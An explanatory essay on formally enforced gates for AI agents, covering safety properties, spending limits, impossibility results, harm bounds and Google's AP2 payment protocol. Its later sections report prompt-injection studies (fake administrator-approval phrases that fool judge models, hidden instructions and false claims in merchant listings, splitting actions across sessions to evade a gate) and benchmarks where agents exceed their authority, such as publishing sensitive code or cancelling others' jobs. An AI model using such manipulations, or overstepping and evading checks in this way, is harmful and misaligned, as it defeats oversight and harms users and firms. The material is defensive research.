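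For the other direction, suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden trace x₁, x₂, x₃, … with no bad prefix, so each of its finite beginnings is also the beginning of some permitted trace. Suppose the agent proposes these actions in order. The gate must allow x₁, because the agent might be starting a permitted trace and transparency forbids interfering with those. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the gate lets the entire forbidden trace through, which contradicts soundness.

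A finite trace is a good prefix exactly when the gate allows all of it, so the gate can serve as the recogniser. A good prefix has a permitted continuation, so transparency requires the gate to allow all of it. If the trace contains a violation, soundness requires the gate to block something.

Ray's definition of soundness needs a small change for this argument to work, because it counts only violations that show in a finite trace. Under that definition, a gate that allows everything would be sound for "a confirmation follows every payment", since that rule has no bad prefixes, and the theorem would be false. The proof works if soundness means that the whole trace obeys the rule, as Ligatti and colleagues define it.

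Ray also shows that a gate that makes random choices can still enforce only safety properties, and that letting a gate replace a forbidden action with a permitted one doesn't enlarge the set of policies it can enforce.

Ray illustrates the theorem with an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules. It must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day, and send nothing after the user has revoked its access. All three are safety properties. A program can check the transfer limit and the revocation rule exactly. But in practice no check can determine with certainty whether an email contains personal data, so the theorem covers that rule only on the assumption that the check is always right.

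### A counter for each supplier and month

The daily transfer limit also shows how much a gate has to store. Suppose the purchasing firm adds a limit of €1,000 per supplier per month. After the first four March orders, the agent has spent €930 with supplier A and €1,000 with supplier B, a total of €1,930. If it had swapped the two suppliers, it would have spent €1,000 with A and €930 with B, for the same total.

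The agent now proposes a €70 order from A. In the first case the order brings spending with A to exactly €1,000 and complies, but in the second it brings that spending to €1,070 and breaks the limit. A gate that stored only the total couldn't distinguish the two cases, so it would have to either allow a violation or block a legitimate order.

The gate therefore needs a separate counter for each key, here a pair of supplier and month. The firm's original €2,000 limit covers all suppliers, so its key is just the month. On 1 April each supplier gets a new key whose counter starts at zero. No counter ever has to go down, but the gate needs a trustworthy clock to determine the month.

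Rules are much easier to analyse if their counters only go up. Before using a set of rules, the firm might want to know whether a rule could ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Two such counters can carry out any computation, so someone could write a rule that blocks an action only if a given program eventually halts. Deciding whether such a rule could ever block anything would mean deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve.

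The question can be answered if counters only go up and each check compares one counter with a fixed number. Once a total passes €2,000, the difference between €2,001 and €5,000 doesn't matter, so the analysis has only finitely many cases. It can also check one supplier at a time, because if a sequence of orders breaks the limit for supplier A, it still does so after the orders to other suppliers are deleted. Ray shows that the analysis then needs memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rules, although it may take a very long time.

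This group excludes rules that compare two counters, such as "never spend more with A than with B", and rules that lower a counter when a supplier gives a refund. The gate can still enforce these rules one order at a time, but the firm cannot be sure that a program can analyse them in advance.

### Sorting the purchasing agent's constraints

These results divide the constraints a firm might want into three groups.

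| Group | Examples | What a gate can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable exactly | The amount, the supplier's place on a list, the date, the monthly total | The agent never breaks the rule through the gate |
| Not enforceable by blocking | The goods arrive; the office never runs out of paper | Only related rules, such as payment after delivery |
| Dependent on a fallible judge | The supplier is reputable; the item suits its purpose | The gate blocks every order that the judge flags |

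A proof about a reputable-supplier rule could show that no order goes through once the judge has flagged it. Readers could easily mistake this for a guarantee that no order goes to a disreputable supplier, which the proof could not give because the judge might be wrong.

The firm could instead have someone vet suppliers and list the good ones, as the original mandate does. The gate can then check exactly whether a supplier is on the list. A person still has to judge the suppliers, but does so once, with time to investigate, and can be held responsible for the decision. The list can still go out of date, and the agent cannot use a good new supplier until someone adds it.

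### Missed violations and wrongly blocked orders

If the firm wants the agent to use new suppliers freely, it needs a judge, such as another language model that scores each order's risk from 0 to 100. The gate then blocks orders that score above some threshold. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 orders, 50 of them from disreputable suppliers, and the judge scores them as follows.

| The gate blocks scores of | Bad orders missed, of 50 | Good orders blocked, of 950 |
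|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 20 (40%) | 19 (2%) |
| 50 or more | 5 (10%) | 95 (10%) |
| 20 or more | 1 (2%) | 380 (40%) |

Lowering the threshold catches more bad orders but blocks more good ones. Because most suppliers are honest, even the middle setting blocks 95 good orders along with 45 bad ones, so about two in three blocked orders are good.

The information a judge has sets a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions for each miss rate. Ray takes this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. A poor judge may wrongly block more actions than this minimum, but adding a second judge that sees the same information cannot bring the rate below it. The firm can lower the minimum only by giving the judge better information, such as the supplier's record in the commercial courts.

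The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of attempts. If the judge misses 10 per cent of bad orders and its errors are independent, someone who gets the agent to propose ten bad orders has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, of getting at least one through. But the errors may not be independent. If all ten orders are from the same supplier and its website misleads the judge, all ten could go through.

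Ray measured the trade-off for 23 models acting as judges. They scored 97 legitimate and 35 malicious instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. When Ray set the threshold for a target miss rate of at most 10 per cent, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1 per cent of the malicious instructions but blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate ones. With a target of 5 per cent, the method blocked every instruction for all 23 judges.

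These results probably understate how well judges can perform. The models saw only short instructions without the surrounding context. Ray also set each threshold using half the data, which included only 17 or 18 malicious examples. With so few, the method can certify a 5 per cent miss rate only by blocking everything. More examples would fix that problem, but the certificate would still be statistical, and would hold only if the violations in use resemble the examples.

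An attacker can word malicious instructions so that a judge is more likely to miss them. Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the instructions. With the threshold fixed, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test. A dishonest supplier could put a similar phrase on its website. Such a phrase has no effect on a gate that compares an amount with €500.

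### The agent that does nothing

An agent that never places an order complies with the firm's entire mandate, since all five formulas apply only to orders. Doing nothing also satisfies any other safety property that permits at least one trace. Every trace begins with nothing having happened, and no continuation can undo a violation of a safety property, so a property that doing nothing violated would forbid every trace. Ligatti and colleagues identify the property that forbids every trace as the one computable safety property that no sound monitor can enforce.

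Schneider makes the same point about the gate. Making a policy stricter never violates the original safety property, so a policy that permits nothing still enforces the original rule. Transparency rules out a gate that blocks too much, but it doesn't help when the agent proposes too little, because the gate then has nothing to let through.

A firm that wants its office to have paper therefore needs a duty, such as "reorder when fewer than five boxes are left", as well as prohibitions. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares the two kinds of rule using a program that runs forever without doing anything visible. The program never performs a forbidden action or reveals a secret, but it fails the duty to answer every request, and a gate can't make it answer.

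### "Never strand a passenger"

Some duties, such as Bice's airline rule "never strand a passenger", are worded like prohibitions, as a spending limit is. Bice told Computertrends that this was a rule and not an instruction. If a storm cancels a flight and the agent does nothing, its passengers are stranded, although the agent has taken no action that a gate could have blocked.

A gate can enforce one part of the rule: "never cancel a passenger's ticket unless the passenger already has a seat on another flight". It can check this when the agent proposes a cancellation, as long as the booking records are accurate. The other part is a duty to find a new seat for every passenger whose flight the storm has cancelled. A deadline would let the airline detect failures, but it wouldn't make more seats available. Greenlight enforces rules by blocking tool calls, according to Help Net Security, so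 its enforcement can guarantee only the first part.

Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reports another airline example from Garman's keynote. An agent must rebook two parents and two small children on the same flight. If it books them one at a time, someone else may take the last seat after the agent has booked three of them. Each booking looks fine when the agent makes it, and blocking the next one won't bring the family together.

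The airline can avoid this by giving the agent a single action that books all four seats or none. The gate then only has to check that the action includes the whole family, which is a safety property. If no flight has four free seats, the agent can comply by doing nothing, which leaves the family at the airport.

### What the impossibility results of 2026 prove

Two papers from 2026 prove that certain kinds of verification are impossible. Pérez-Acle considers an agent that writes programs in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on how long they run. A gatekeeper must decide from the code alone whether each program may run, basing every decision on finite evidence that a machine can check.

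The paper considers three rules separately: the program never performs a forbidden action, its published output never depends on a secret, and it eventually answers every request. For the first rule, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the forbidden action happens. But no method can approve every compliant program without also approving some that break the rule. For each of the other two rules, no method can confirm all the compliant programs, and no method can confirm all the violations.

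The proof for forbidden actions uses the halting problem. For any program M, we can write a second program that runs M internally and places a €600 order if M stops. The second program complies with the €500 limit if and only if M runs forever. A method that could recognize every compliant program could therefore also recognize every program that runs forever, and no such method exists.

Pérez-Acle gives a concrete version based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program searches for a counterexample and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. Certifying the program as safe would require proving the conjecture, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem.

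The paper also shows how to build, for any given set of sound rules, a safe program that those rules cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate that it is safe under the rules, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Sound rules cannot certify this program, because it would then find the certificate and do something forbidden. Since no certificate exists, the program never performs the action and is therefore safe. Its code is only slightly longer than the rule checker's.

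A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the time is up. But for some programs, any checker that is always right must take about as long as the limit. Such programs are rare unless someone designs them. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, and among those whose behaviour could be determined, a trial run of 128 steps caught every one that performed the forbidden action.

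A proof about the purchasing agent's gate is still possible, because the gate only has to check the order in front of it, whereas Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has to predict what an arbitrary program will do. Suppose the agent is the Goldbach program and will propose a €600 order if it finds a counterexample. Nobody needs to know whether it will, because the gate compares €600 with the €500 limit and blocks the order. The containment proof likewise concerns only the gate and doesn't classify agents as safe or unsafe. This is why Pérez-Acle lists runtime monitors among the mechanisms the theorem doesn't apply to. The theorem would become relevant if the firm let its agent submit shell commands and used the gate to judge them from their text.

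Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a different measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Ten thousand zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while ten thousand random digits usually have high complexity. Hasan encodes an agent's input, its output and the policy together as a string x. By Hasan's theorem, every sound proof system has a limit such that, for any n above it, the system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n".

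The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such a statement for a very large n. A short program could then search all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and output the x it mentions. The program would contain little more than the proof system and the number n, which takes only about log n digits to write. So x would have a short description, and the statement that its complexity exceeds n would be false.

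Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This does not follow, because the theorem's obstacle is proving that a case is complex, which the gate never needs to do. Suppose the agent orders toner for €90 and the order includes a delivery note of a million random characters. This makes the order extremely complex, but the gate only has to compare 90 with 500 to check it against the €500 limit.

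## How much harm does a proved constraint rule out?

A purchasing agent can comply with its mandate and still spend €90 on useless toner, or €1,990 over four orders. The proof can limit such losses but doesn't prevent them. To find the limit, the firm has to work out which traces the specification permits and how much the worst of them would cost.

### Deriving the harm bound

Let M now stand for the set of traces that the specification permits, and let h(x) be the harm in euros that a trace x does to the firm. The harm bound B is the largest value of h(x) over all x in M. If every trace the agent can produce lies in M, then none of them does more than B euros of harm. If h(x) can grow without limit inside M, there is no finite B, and the proof sets no upper limit on the harm even though every trace complies.

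The argument has three premises. The proof must be sound, so that the gate keeps every trace in M. Every effect the agent has on the world must pass through the gate. Harm must depend only on events that the model represents, because otherwise nobody could calculate h(x) from the trace.

The last premise often fails. Suppose the agent buys cheap toner for €90 and the toner ruins a €3,000 printer. The trace contains only the €90 order, so it would look the same if the toner had been fine. The firm's total harm is therefore H = h(x) + u, where h(x) is the harm from modelled events and u is all other harm. The proof shows that H ≤ B + u, but it does not bound u. Here u is €3,000, so H is €3,090, which is more than the monthly limit.

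An agent can also cause unmodelled harm through what it writes. Moon and Varshney exclude deception and manipulation from their guarantee because a policy on typed actions cannot refer to the meaning of an agent's text. If the ordering tool has a free-text box for delivery instructions, the agent could use a €20 order to tell a supplier about the firm's planned redundancies.

### Limits on single orders and on totals

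For direct spending, h(x) is the money the agent pays out, assuming pessimistically that the goods are worthless or never arrive. If the firm sets only the €500 limit on each order, n orders can cost up to €500n, and the specification doesn't limit n. The harm bound is therefore infinite, even though the gate checks every order correctly.

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) compares two gates on 500 requests for financial transfers, each acceptable by itself. The first gate judged every request separately and approved all 500. The second used the same scoring rules but also considered a record of the agent's recent behaviour. It approved only 2 requests without human involvement and refused every request after the 11th. If each request had been a €500 order, the first gate would have approved €250,000 without human involvement, and the second €1,000.

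The monthly limit caps the purchasing agent's spending at €2,000 per calendar month, or €8,000 over a mandate that runs from 1 March to 30 June 2027. Because the limit resets each month, the agent can spend €2,000 on 31 March and another €2,000 on 1 April. A firm that wants to risk no more than €2,000 before a person checks the accounts has to check them before each reset, or apply the limit to any 31 consecutive days instead of each calendar month.

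### Dividing one budget among ten helpers

The bound can also grow when the agent delegates. If it creates ten helpers to handle different kinds of supplies, the total they can spend depends on how the agent passes on the monthly limit, as it did with the two helpers who could spend €4,000 between them.

| Arrangement | Most the ten can spend in a month | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each helper gets a copy of the €2,000 limit | €20,000 | The total rises with every new helper |
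| All ten share one €2,000 counter | €2,000 | Every helper needs a connection to the counter |
| Each helper gets its own €200 | €2,000 | No helper can place a €300 order, even if the others have spent nothing |

Fernandez's gate keeps a separate record for each agent, so each new agent gets its own copy of the limit. In a test with several agents making the same kind of request, every agent got exactly two approvals, so N agents got 2N. Fernandez counts this as a success because the total grew no faster than the number of agents, but it doesn't bound the harm if an agent can create more agents.

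When each helper gets its own share, the total can be proved by induction to stay within the limit. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) uses such a proof for teams of coding agents. The rule is that an agent's budget must cover its own spending plus the budgets it gives to its helpers. A helper that delegates nothing spends at most its own budget. If each helper and everyone below it together stay within that helper's budget, the rule ensures that the parent and everyone below it stay within the parent's budget. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the top. For example, the purchasing agent could keep €500 and give ten helpers €150 each, because 500 + 10 × 150 = 2,000, which is its limit.

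In a related theorem, *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that a compromised sub-agent can never reach more than its parent could, provided that it inherits a record of what the parent has already used. If the purchasing agent has spent €1,500 of its €2,000 before delegating, its helper starts with €500. But the theorem compares each sub-agent only with those above it, so ten helpers created at that point could each start with €500 and spend €5,000 between them unless they also share a counter.

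*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a lost message can cause overspending even when the budget is divided correctly. Suppose €1,000 of the month's limit remains and the agent gives two helpers €500 each. The second helper spends its share. The first sends a €500 order, but the supplier's confirmation never arrives, so the controlling program eventually treats the order as failed and returns the €500 to the pool. The second helper spends that money too. Then the supplier processes the first helper's order, and the firm has spent €1,500 when only €1,000 remained.

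Zhu and Wang prevent this by keeping the money reserved until there is reliable evidence about what happened to the order. If no evidence ever comes, the program never reuses the €500, however long it has waited, because the supplier may still process the order. Zhu and Wang prove that total spending then stays within the budget through crashes, repeated messages and late payments, assuming among other things that every payment passes through the gateway and that its receipts are authentic.

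They also show that a shared counter cannot always be available. If a network failure separates two helpers while €500 remains, neither can find out whether the other has spent it. If both are allowed to spend it, the firm could pay out €1,000. To prevent that, the firm must either have decided in advance who may spend the money or make at least one helper wait.

### Payments that come later

In all these examples, the cost of an order is known when the gate checks it. Suppose instead that the agent signs a contract to rent a printer for 36 months at €400 a month. The gate checks a payment of €400 and allows it because it is below both limits. The firm now owes 36 × €400 = €14,400, and the supplier will collect the other 35 payments by direct debit, without another order from the agent. In the notation above, h(x) is €400 and u is €14,000.

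The firm can include that €14,000 in the model by changing what the gate counts. Zhu and Wang's gateway reserves the largest amount an operation could cost before sending it. If aᵢ meant the whole commitment, the rental would count as €14,400 and the gate would block it. A contract the firm could cancel after three months without a penalty would count as €1,200, still above the limit for one order. Some contracts, such as one for a printing service that charges by the page, have no maximum amount. The gate would have to refuse those or require a cap.

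### Why the bound holds for a hostile agent

B depends only on the permitted traces and the harm each would do, so the bound, like the containment proof, holds whether the agent is mistaken, manipulated or hostile. Racioppi writes that, at worst, a compromised agent under Mandato can use everything its mandate grants, and therefore recommends narrow scopes and quotas.

Muruaga's experiments show how much harm a mandate can still allow. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and assumed that the agent had already obeyed the attacker, so only the gate could stop the attack. The gate blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, because these combined two actions that its rules did not allow together, such as reading a confidential file and then sending a message outside the organisation. Of 510 attacks meant to do direct harm, 308 succeeded. Most of these were single actions that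 the agent had permission to take, and Muruaga leaves checking their details to other tools.

Because B is a maximum, the average loss could be anything from zero to B, and the firm can only estimate it by observing how its agent behaves. An agent that overpays by €30 a month and one that sends €2,000 to a fraudster every month have the same harm bound. If the firm lowers the limit to €1,500, it saves €500 a month with the second agent and possibly nothing with the first.

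This makes the bound most useful for deciding how much authority to grant. A firm that could survive losing €2,000 a month can give that limit to an agent it knows little about. The firm also needs an estimate of the average loss to decide whether the agent is worth using.

### What agents do without a gate

In the authorisation benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs, which gives some idea of how often a gate would have something to block. Each task has an instruction from the user, completion criteria, and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent has no permission to post there, but in one run it published sensitive code in a reply and then reported the correct fix.

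Every task can be completed without overstepping, and the agent can ask a simulated user for guidance at any time. A language model then judges from the record of the run whether the task was completed and whether the agent took a listed action. On 100 runs that a person also checked, the model's judgment about overstepping matched the person's in 97.

Agents overstepped their authority in 1,209 of the 6,327 runs where they completed the task, or 19.1 per cent, almost the same as the overall rate. More reasoning hardly changed the rate, which was 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort.

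In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent, agents overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient official procedure, and in 17.6 per cent when someone had planted malicious text. A defence against malicious text alone would miss the more common case, so a bound that holds whatever the pressure is valuable.

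These figures measure how often agents exceeded their authority, not how much harm they did. Of the 1,315 runs in which an agent overstepped, 481 were in tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm. The rates are also probably higher than in everyday work, because the tasks were designed to tempt agents to overstep. But the judge checked only for the listed actions and would have missed any others.

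Zhang and colleagues do not count how many of their limits a gate could check exactly, but their detection methods give a rough indication. For file and terminal tasks, ordinary programs compare the original and final states, while for actions that depend on meaning, the language model has to interpret the record. A gate could easily enforce the forum limit by letting the agent read posts but not write them.

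Other limits would be much harder to write down. In one task, a performer asks the AI agent to send some show dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent must not send the full records, which include guest lists and ticket barcodes. One AI agent sent the dates along with the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human checker judged that this went beyond the instruction, but the language model did not. The performer would have to decide which fields the booking agent may receive before anyone could write this limit as a constraint.

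Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that did not ask. But in 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked and overstepped, it asked only after its first unauthorised action. Mandato's "confirm" class would require the user's approval before the action.

### Harm by omission

Suppose the purchasing agent orders nothing in March, the office runs out of toner the day before a tender is due, and the firm loses a contract worth €30,000. The trace is empty and complies with every constraint. If h(x) counts only spending, then h(x) is zero and the whole €30,000 falls under u.

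The firm could redefine h(x) to include the cost of missing supplies, but then the gate could not reduce the bound below €30,000. The empty trace is always in M, so B is at least the harm of doing nothing, however strict the spending limits are.

*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often omissions make an agent's work unsafe, using coding agents on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether code is secure as well as whether it works. One agent added a "Remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The option worked, and no single action in the run was forbidden, but the agent never added a check for expired sessions, so an old login cookie stayed valid longer than it should have.

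Among runs by the model GLM-5.3 that produced working code, 80.77 per cent failed the security tests. Feng and colleagues found a forbidden action in 30.00 per cent of these runs and a missing safety step in 56.92 per cent; some runs had both. A perfect detector of forbidden actions would therefore have missed the 50.77 per cent of runs that failed without taking a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 33.52 per cent for forbidden actions and 45.60 per cent for missing safety steps.

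A language model assigned these labels, and the two kinds of failure are not always easy to tell apart. The login feature, for example, could also be described as a forbidden release of insecure code. The proportions may differ for agents that buy supplies or book flights. Still, the security tests failed whatever the label, and a gate that approved each code edit separately would have had no reason to block the login feature.

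Detecting omissions is also difficult. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark of 240 runs, half of which ended with safety steps missing, and asked 14 models to list the missing steps. The best model found 48.97 per cent of them. A model they trained for this task found 57.52 per cent, and when it advised a coding agent, the agent completed 15.1 per cent of tasks securely, up from 6.5 per cent. This is an improvement, but it comes with no guarantee comparable to that of a spending limit.

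### Harm from several agents that all comply

Spending adds up, so the firm can bound the joint spending of several agents by adding their limits. Some other harms arise only when the actions of several agents combine. Suppose a contracts agent may read supplier A's confidential price list and write notes in a shared order file, and the purchasing agent may read that file and email suppliers. The contracts agent copies A's prices into the notes. The purchasing agent, which cannot detect that the prices are confidential, sends the notes to supplier B and asks for a better offer. The firm has broken its confidentiality agreement with A, although both agents kept to their mandates.

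*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) describes context-fragmented violations, in which each action passes a check against the acting agent's own information, but a check against all the information together shows that the sequence breaks a rule of the organisation. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can jointly reach a forbidden capability that neither could reach alone. Its counterexample needs only three capabilities: two harmless ones and a forbidden one that requires both. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) likewise concludes that separate proofs of safety do not prove that the group is safe.

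A joint guarantee is still possible, although these results rule out a shortcut to it. A single gate that handles both agents and keeps a common history can enforce the rule "send nothing outside the firm after anyone has copied confidential prices into the file", which is a safety property. Muruaga's gate checks combinations of this kind, but it keeps a separate history for each session, and an attacker got past it by splitting the actions between two sessions. The firm also has to think of the dangerous combination before it can write the rule.

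A group of agents sometimes does badly without breaking any rule that the firm could have written. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated 4 to 16 researchers sharing an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Either a single coordinating agent served everyone, or each researcher had a separate agent that could message the others. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64 per cent and the separate agents scored 30 per cent.

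The agents had no formal mandates, so the experiment did not measure compliance. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent, which a mandate might forbid. Opus 5 agents never did this, yet as a group they still achieved less than half as much value as the coordinator. Larger teams tended to score lower because fewer of their agents did anything and they spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished.

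A limit on the shared budget would not have recovered that value, because the agents could waste the budget without exceeding it. Paliskara and colleagues got better results by adding a lead agent and telling it to rank the jobs by value. The Claude teams with 4 or 8 researchers then did better than the single coordinator.

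## Why can an agent keep every constraint and still choose badly?

In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Shawn Bice of AWS compares Greenlight's rules to those of chess, where the game itself, not a prompt, determines how the pieces move. The comparison also shows a limit of such rules. A program that makes only legal moves can still lose every game, so a proof that its moves are legal doesn't show how well it plays.

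The proof about the purchasing agent has the same limit. It shows that every order is permitted, but some permitted orders are much better for the firm than others.

### Two suitable printers

Suppose the firm needs four printers in March. Printers are on its list of office supplies, and supplier A sells two models that would do the job equally well, one for €180 and one for €480. The agent orders the printers one at a time and buys nothing else that month.

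| €480 printers | €180 printers | Total spent | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | €720 | €0 |
| 1 | 3 | €1,020 | €300 |
| 2 | 2 | €1,320 | €600 |
| 3 | 1 | €1,620 | €900 |
| 4 | 0 | €1,920 | €1,200 |

The agent complies in all five cases because no order exceeds €500 and no total exceeds €2,000. The firm's proof applies equally to the first row and the last.

To define the waste in general, let M again be the set of permitted traces, and let v(x) be the value of a trace x to the firm in euros, net of its cost. If x* is the best trace in M, the loss from choosing x instead is L(x) = v(x*) − v(x). In the last row, the printers are equally useful and differ only in price, so L(x) is 1,920 − 720 = €1,200.

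The proof that x is in M does not use v. If the firm's preferences were reversed, perhaps because a department wanted to use up its budget before the financial year ended, four €480 printers would be the best choice in the table and four €180 printers the worst. The constraints, the gate's code and the proof would stay the same, so the proof can't be evidence that the agent acts on either set of preferences.

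L(x) also differs from the harm covered by the harm bound. For direct spending, that bound is calculated as if everything the agent buys were worthless, whereas here the firm gets four working printers but pays too much for them. L(x) can exceed the spending limit if a good choice would have earned or saved the firm more than the limit. Ordering toner in time for a €30,000 tender would have been such a choice.

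An agent that buys a €180 printer may have chosen well even if the printer breaks after a week, so v(x) should be the value the firm could reasonably have expected when the agent placed the order. Someone has to estimate that value, and the order record is of limited help because it lists only the printers the agent bought. An auditor could confirm from the record that the agent spent €1,920 within its mandate without learning that a €180 model existed.

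### How Google's payment protocol works

Companies are already building payment systems around mandates like this. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2 and contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group now working on it.

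AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy certain goods. A payment mandate shows the credential provider (the company that supplies the card details or other means of payment) that the agent may pay for them. Each has an open form, which sets constraints before the agent has found anything to buy, and a closed form, which authorises one particular purchase.

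When the user is present, the user approves the closed mandates directly, after seeing the final cart. When the user is absent, the agent works from open mandates. For one of the firm's printers, the process would go like this:

1. The agent drafts open mandates that allow, say, one printer from supplier A for at most €500. Someone at the firm approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen whose software may not use a language model, and that software signs them. The mandates name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
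2. The agent chooses a printer, and the supplier signs a checkout that lists the product and price.
3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key. Both contain a hash of the supplier's checkout, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the cart.
4. The supplier verifies the signatures and the hash, and checks the cart against the constraints in the open checkout mandate. The credential provider checks the payment in the same way before it releases a payment credential.
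5. The payment processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout and takes the payment. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Ordinary deterministic code must do all of this checking, even at a company that uses language models for everything else. AP2 therefore has gates at the supplier and the credential provider that the agent doesn't control.

### Constraints that are either true or false

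The gates can check only the constraints in the mandates. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes constraints on the amount, the payee, the date and the total budget. The budget constraint requires that the requested amount plus all earlier ones not exceed the maximum, as in the firm's formula tᵢ + aᵢ ≤ 2000. A payment either meets each of these constraints or doesn't, and none of them compares it with another payment the agent could have made.

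The checkout mandate can also list acceptable products. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. The merchant must accept a cart with socks and either pair of shoes, but reject one with both pairs of shoes. If the firm listed both printers as acceptable, either one would pass the supplier's check.

Another request in the documentation is for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to write into a mandate. Closeness to the stage is a matter of degree, and AP2 defines no constraint that covers it. Developers can add new types of constraint, such as one that accepts only seats in the first ten rows, but that constraint would accept the worst of those seats as well as the best.

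AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* acknowledges that prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the agent reads in order to change what it does, may make an agent choose malicious products or make poor purchases. The document assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker, much as Moon and Varshney do. It relies on the constraints to keep the worst-case impact "strictly bounded".

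### Manipulating a choice the mandate allows

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) published the first prompt-injection attacks on AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. With ordinary product descriptions, the agent ranked relevant shoes first in all ten trials. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten, and six of those rankings clearly went against something the user had asked for, such as a brand. In a separate attack, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in two of ten trials. The mandates remained valid throughout. The study was small, with one model and one request, and it tested no defences.

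Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, went much further. In their tests, the user was honest and a malicious merchant controlled the text of its own product listings. They ran AP2's sample shopping agent on Google's small Flash-Lite models, the samples' default, and used the listing text to manipulate three different parts of a purchase.

| What the merchant's text changes | Model | Trials | Success rate |
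|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looks up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| What goes into the signed cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Which of the displayed products the agent chooses | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

The first two manipulations give the agent an instruction, which a well-trained model can learn to ignore when it comes from a merchant. The third makes a false claim, for example that the cheaper product is no longer available. The agent then concludes that it should choose the more expensive one, and there is no instruction for it to recognise and refuse.

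The third row of the table uses a newer model, so the rates do not show which manipulation works best. False claims succeeded against the older model in only 23.3 per cent of trials. Louck and colleagues also improved their wording over several rounds, which raised the success rate from 32 to 90 per cent for the first manipulation and from 14 to 56 per cent for the second. The results therefore reflect a persistent attacker and give little indication of how often shoppers' agents meet such text.

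False claims worked to some extent on every Google model tested, with success rates from 23.3 to 73.3 per cent across 17 of them. Larger models did not resist better. For example, the claims misled Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61.9 per cent of trials. They misled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 41.1 per cent, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2 per cent. Claude typically declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third product.

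The result for Claude Opus 5 shows that a commercial model can treat a merchant's claim as something to verify. But this is an empirical result from 90 scenarios, and a firm could not have predicted it from the model's price or general ability.

The problem also occurs outside AP2. Louck and colleagues tested two unrelated systems for building agents, and a false claim made the agent switch to the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials on uAgents and 29 of 30 on CoralOS. They also tested Google's consumer assistant. It rejected their most effective claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but when it read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. A more expensive version of the assistant did so in 11 of 13 trials, and in one of the other two it correctly identified the text as an attempt to manipulate it.

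### What the checks can catch

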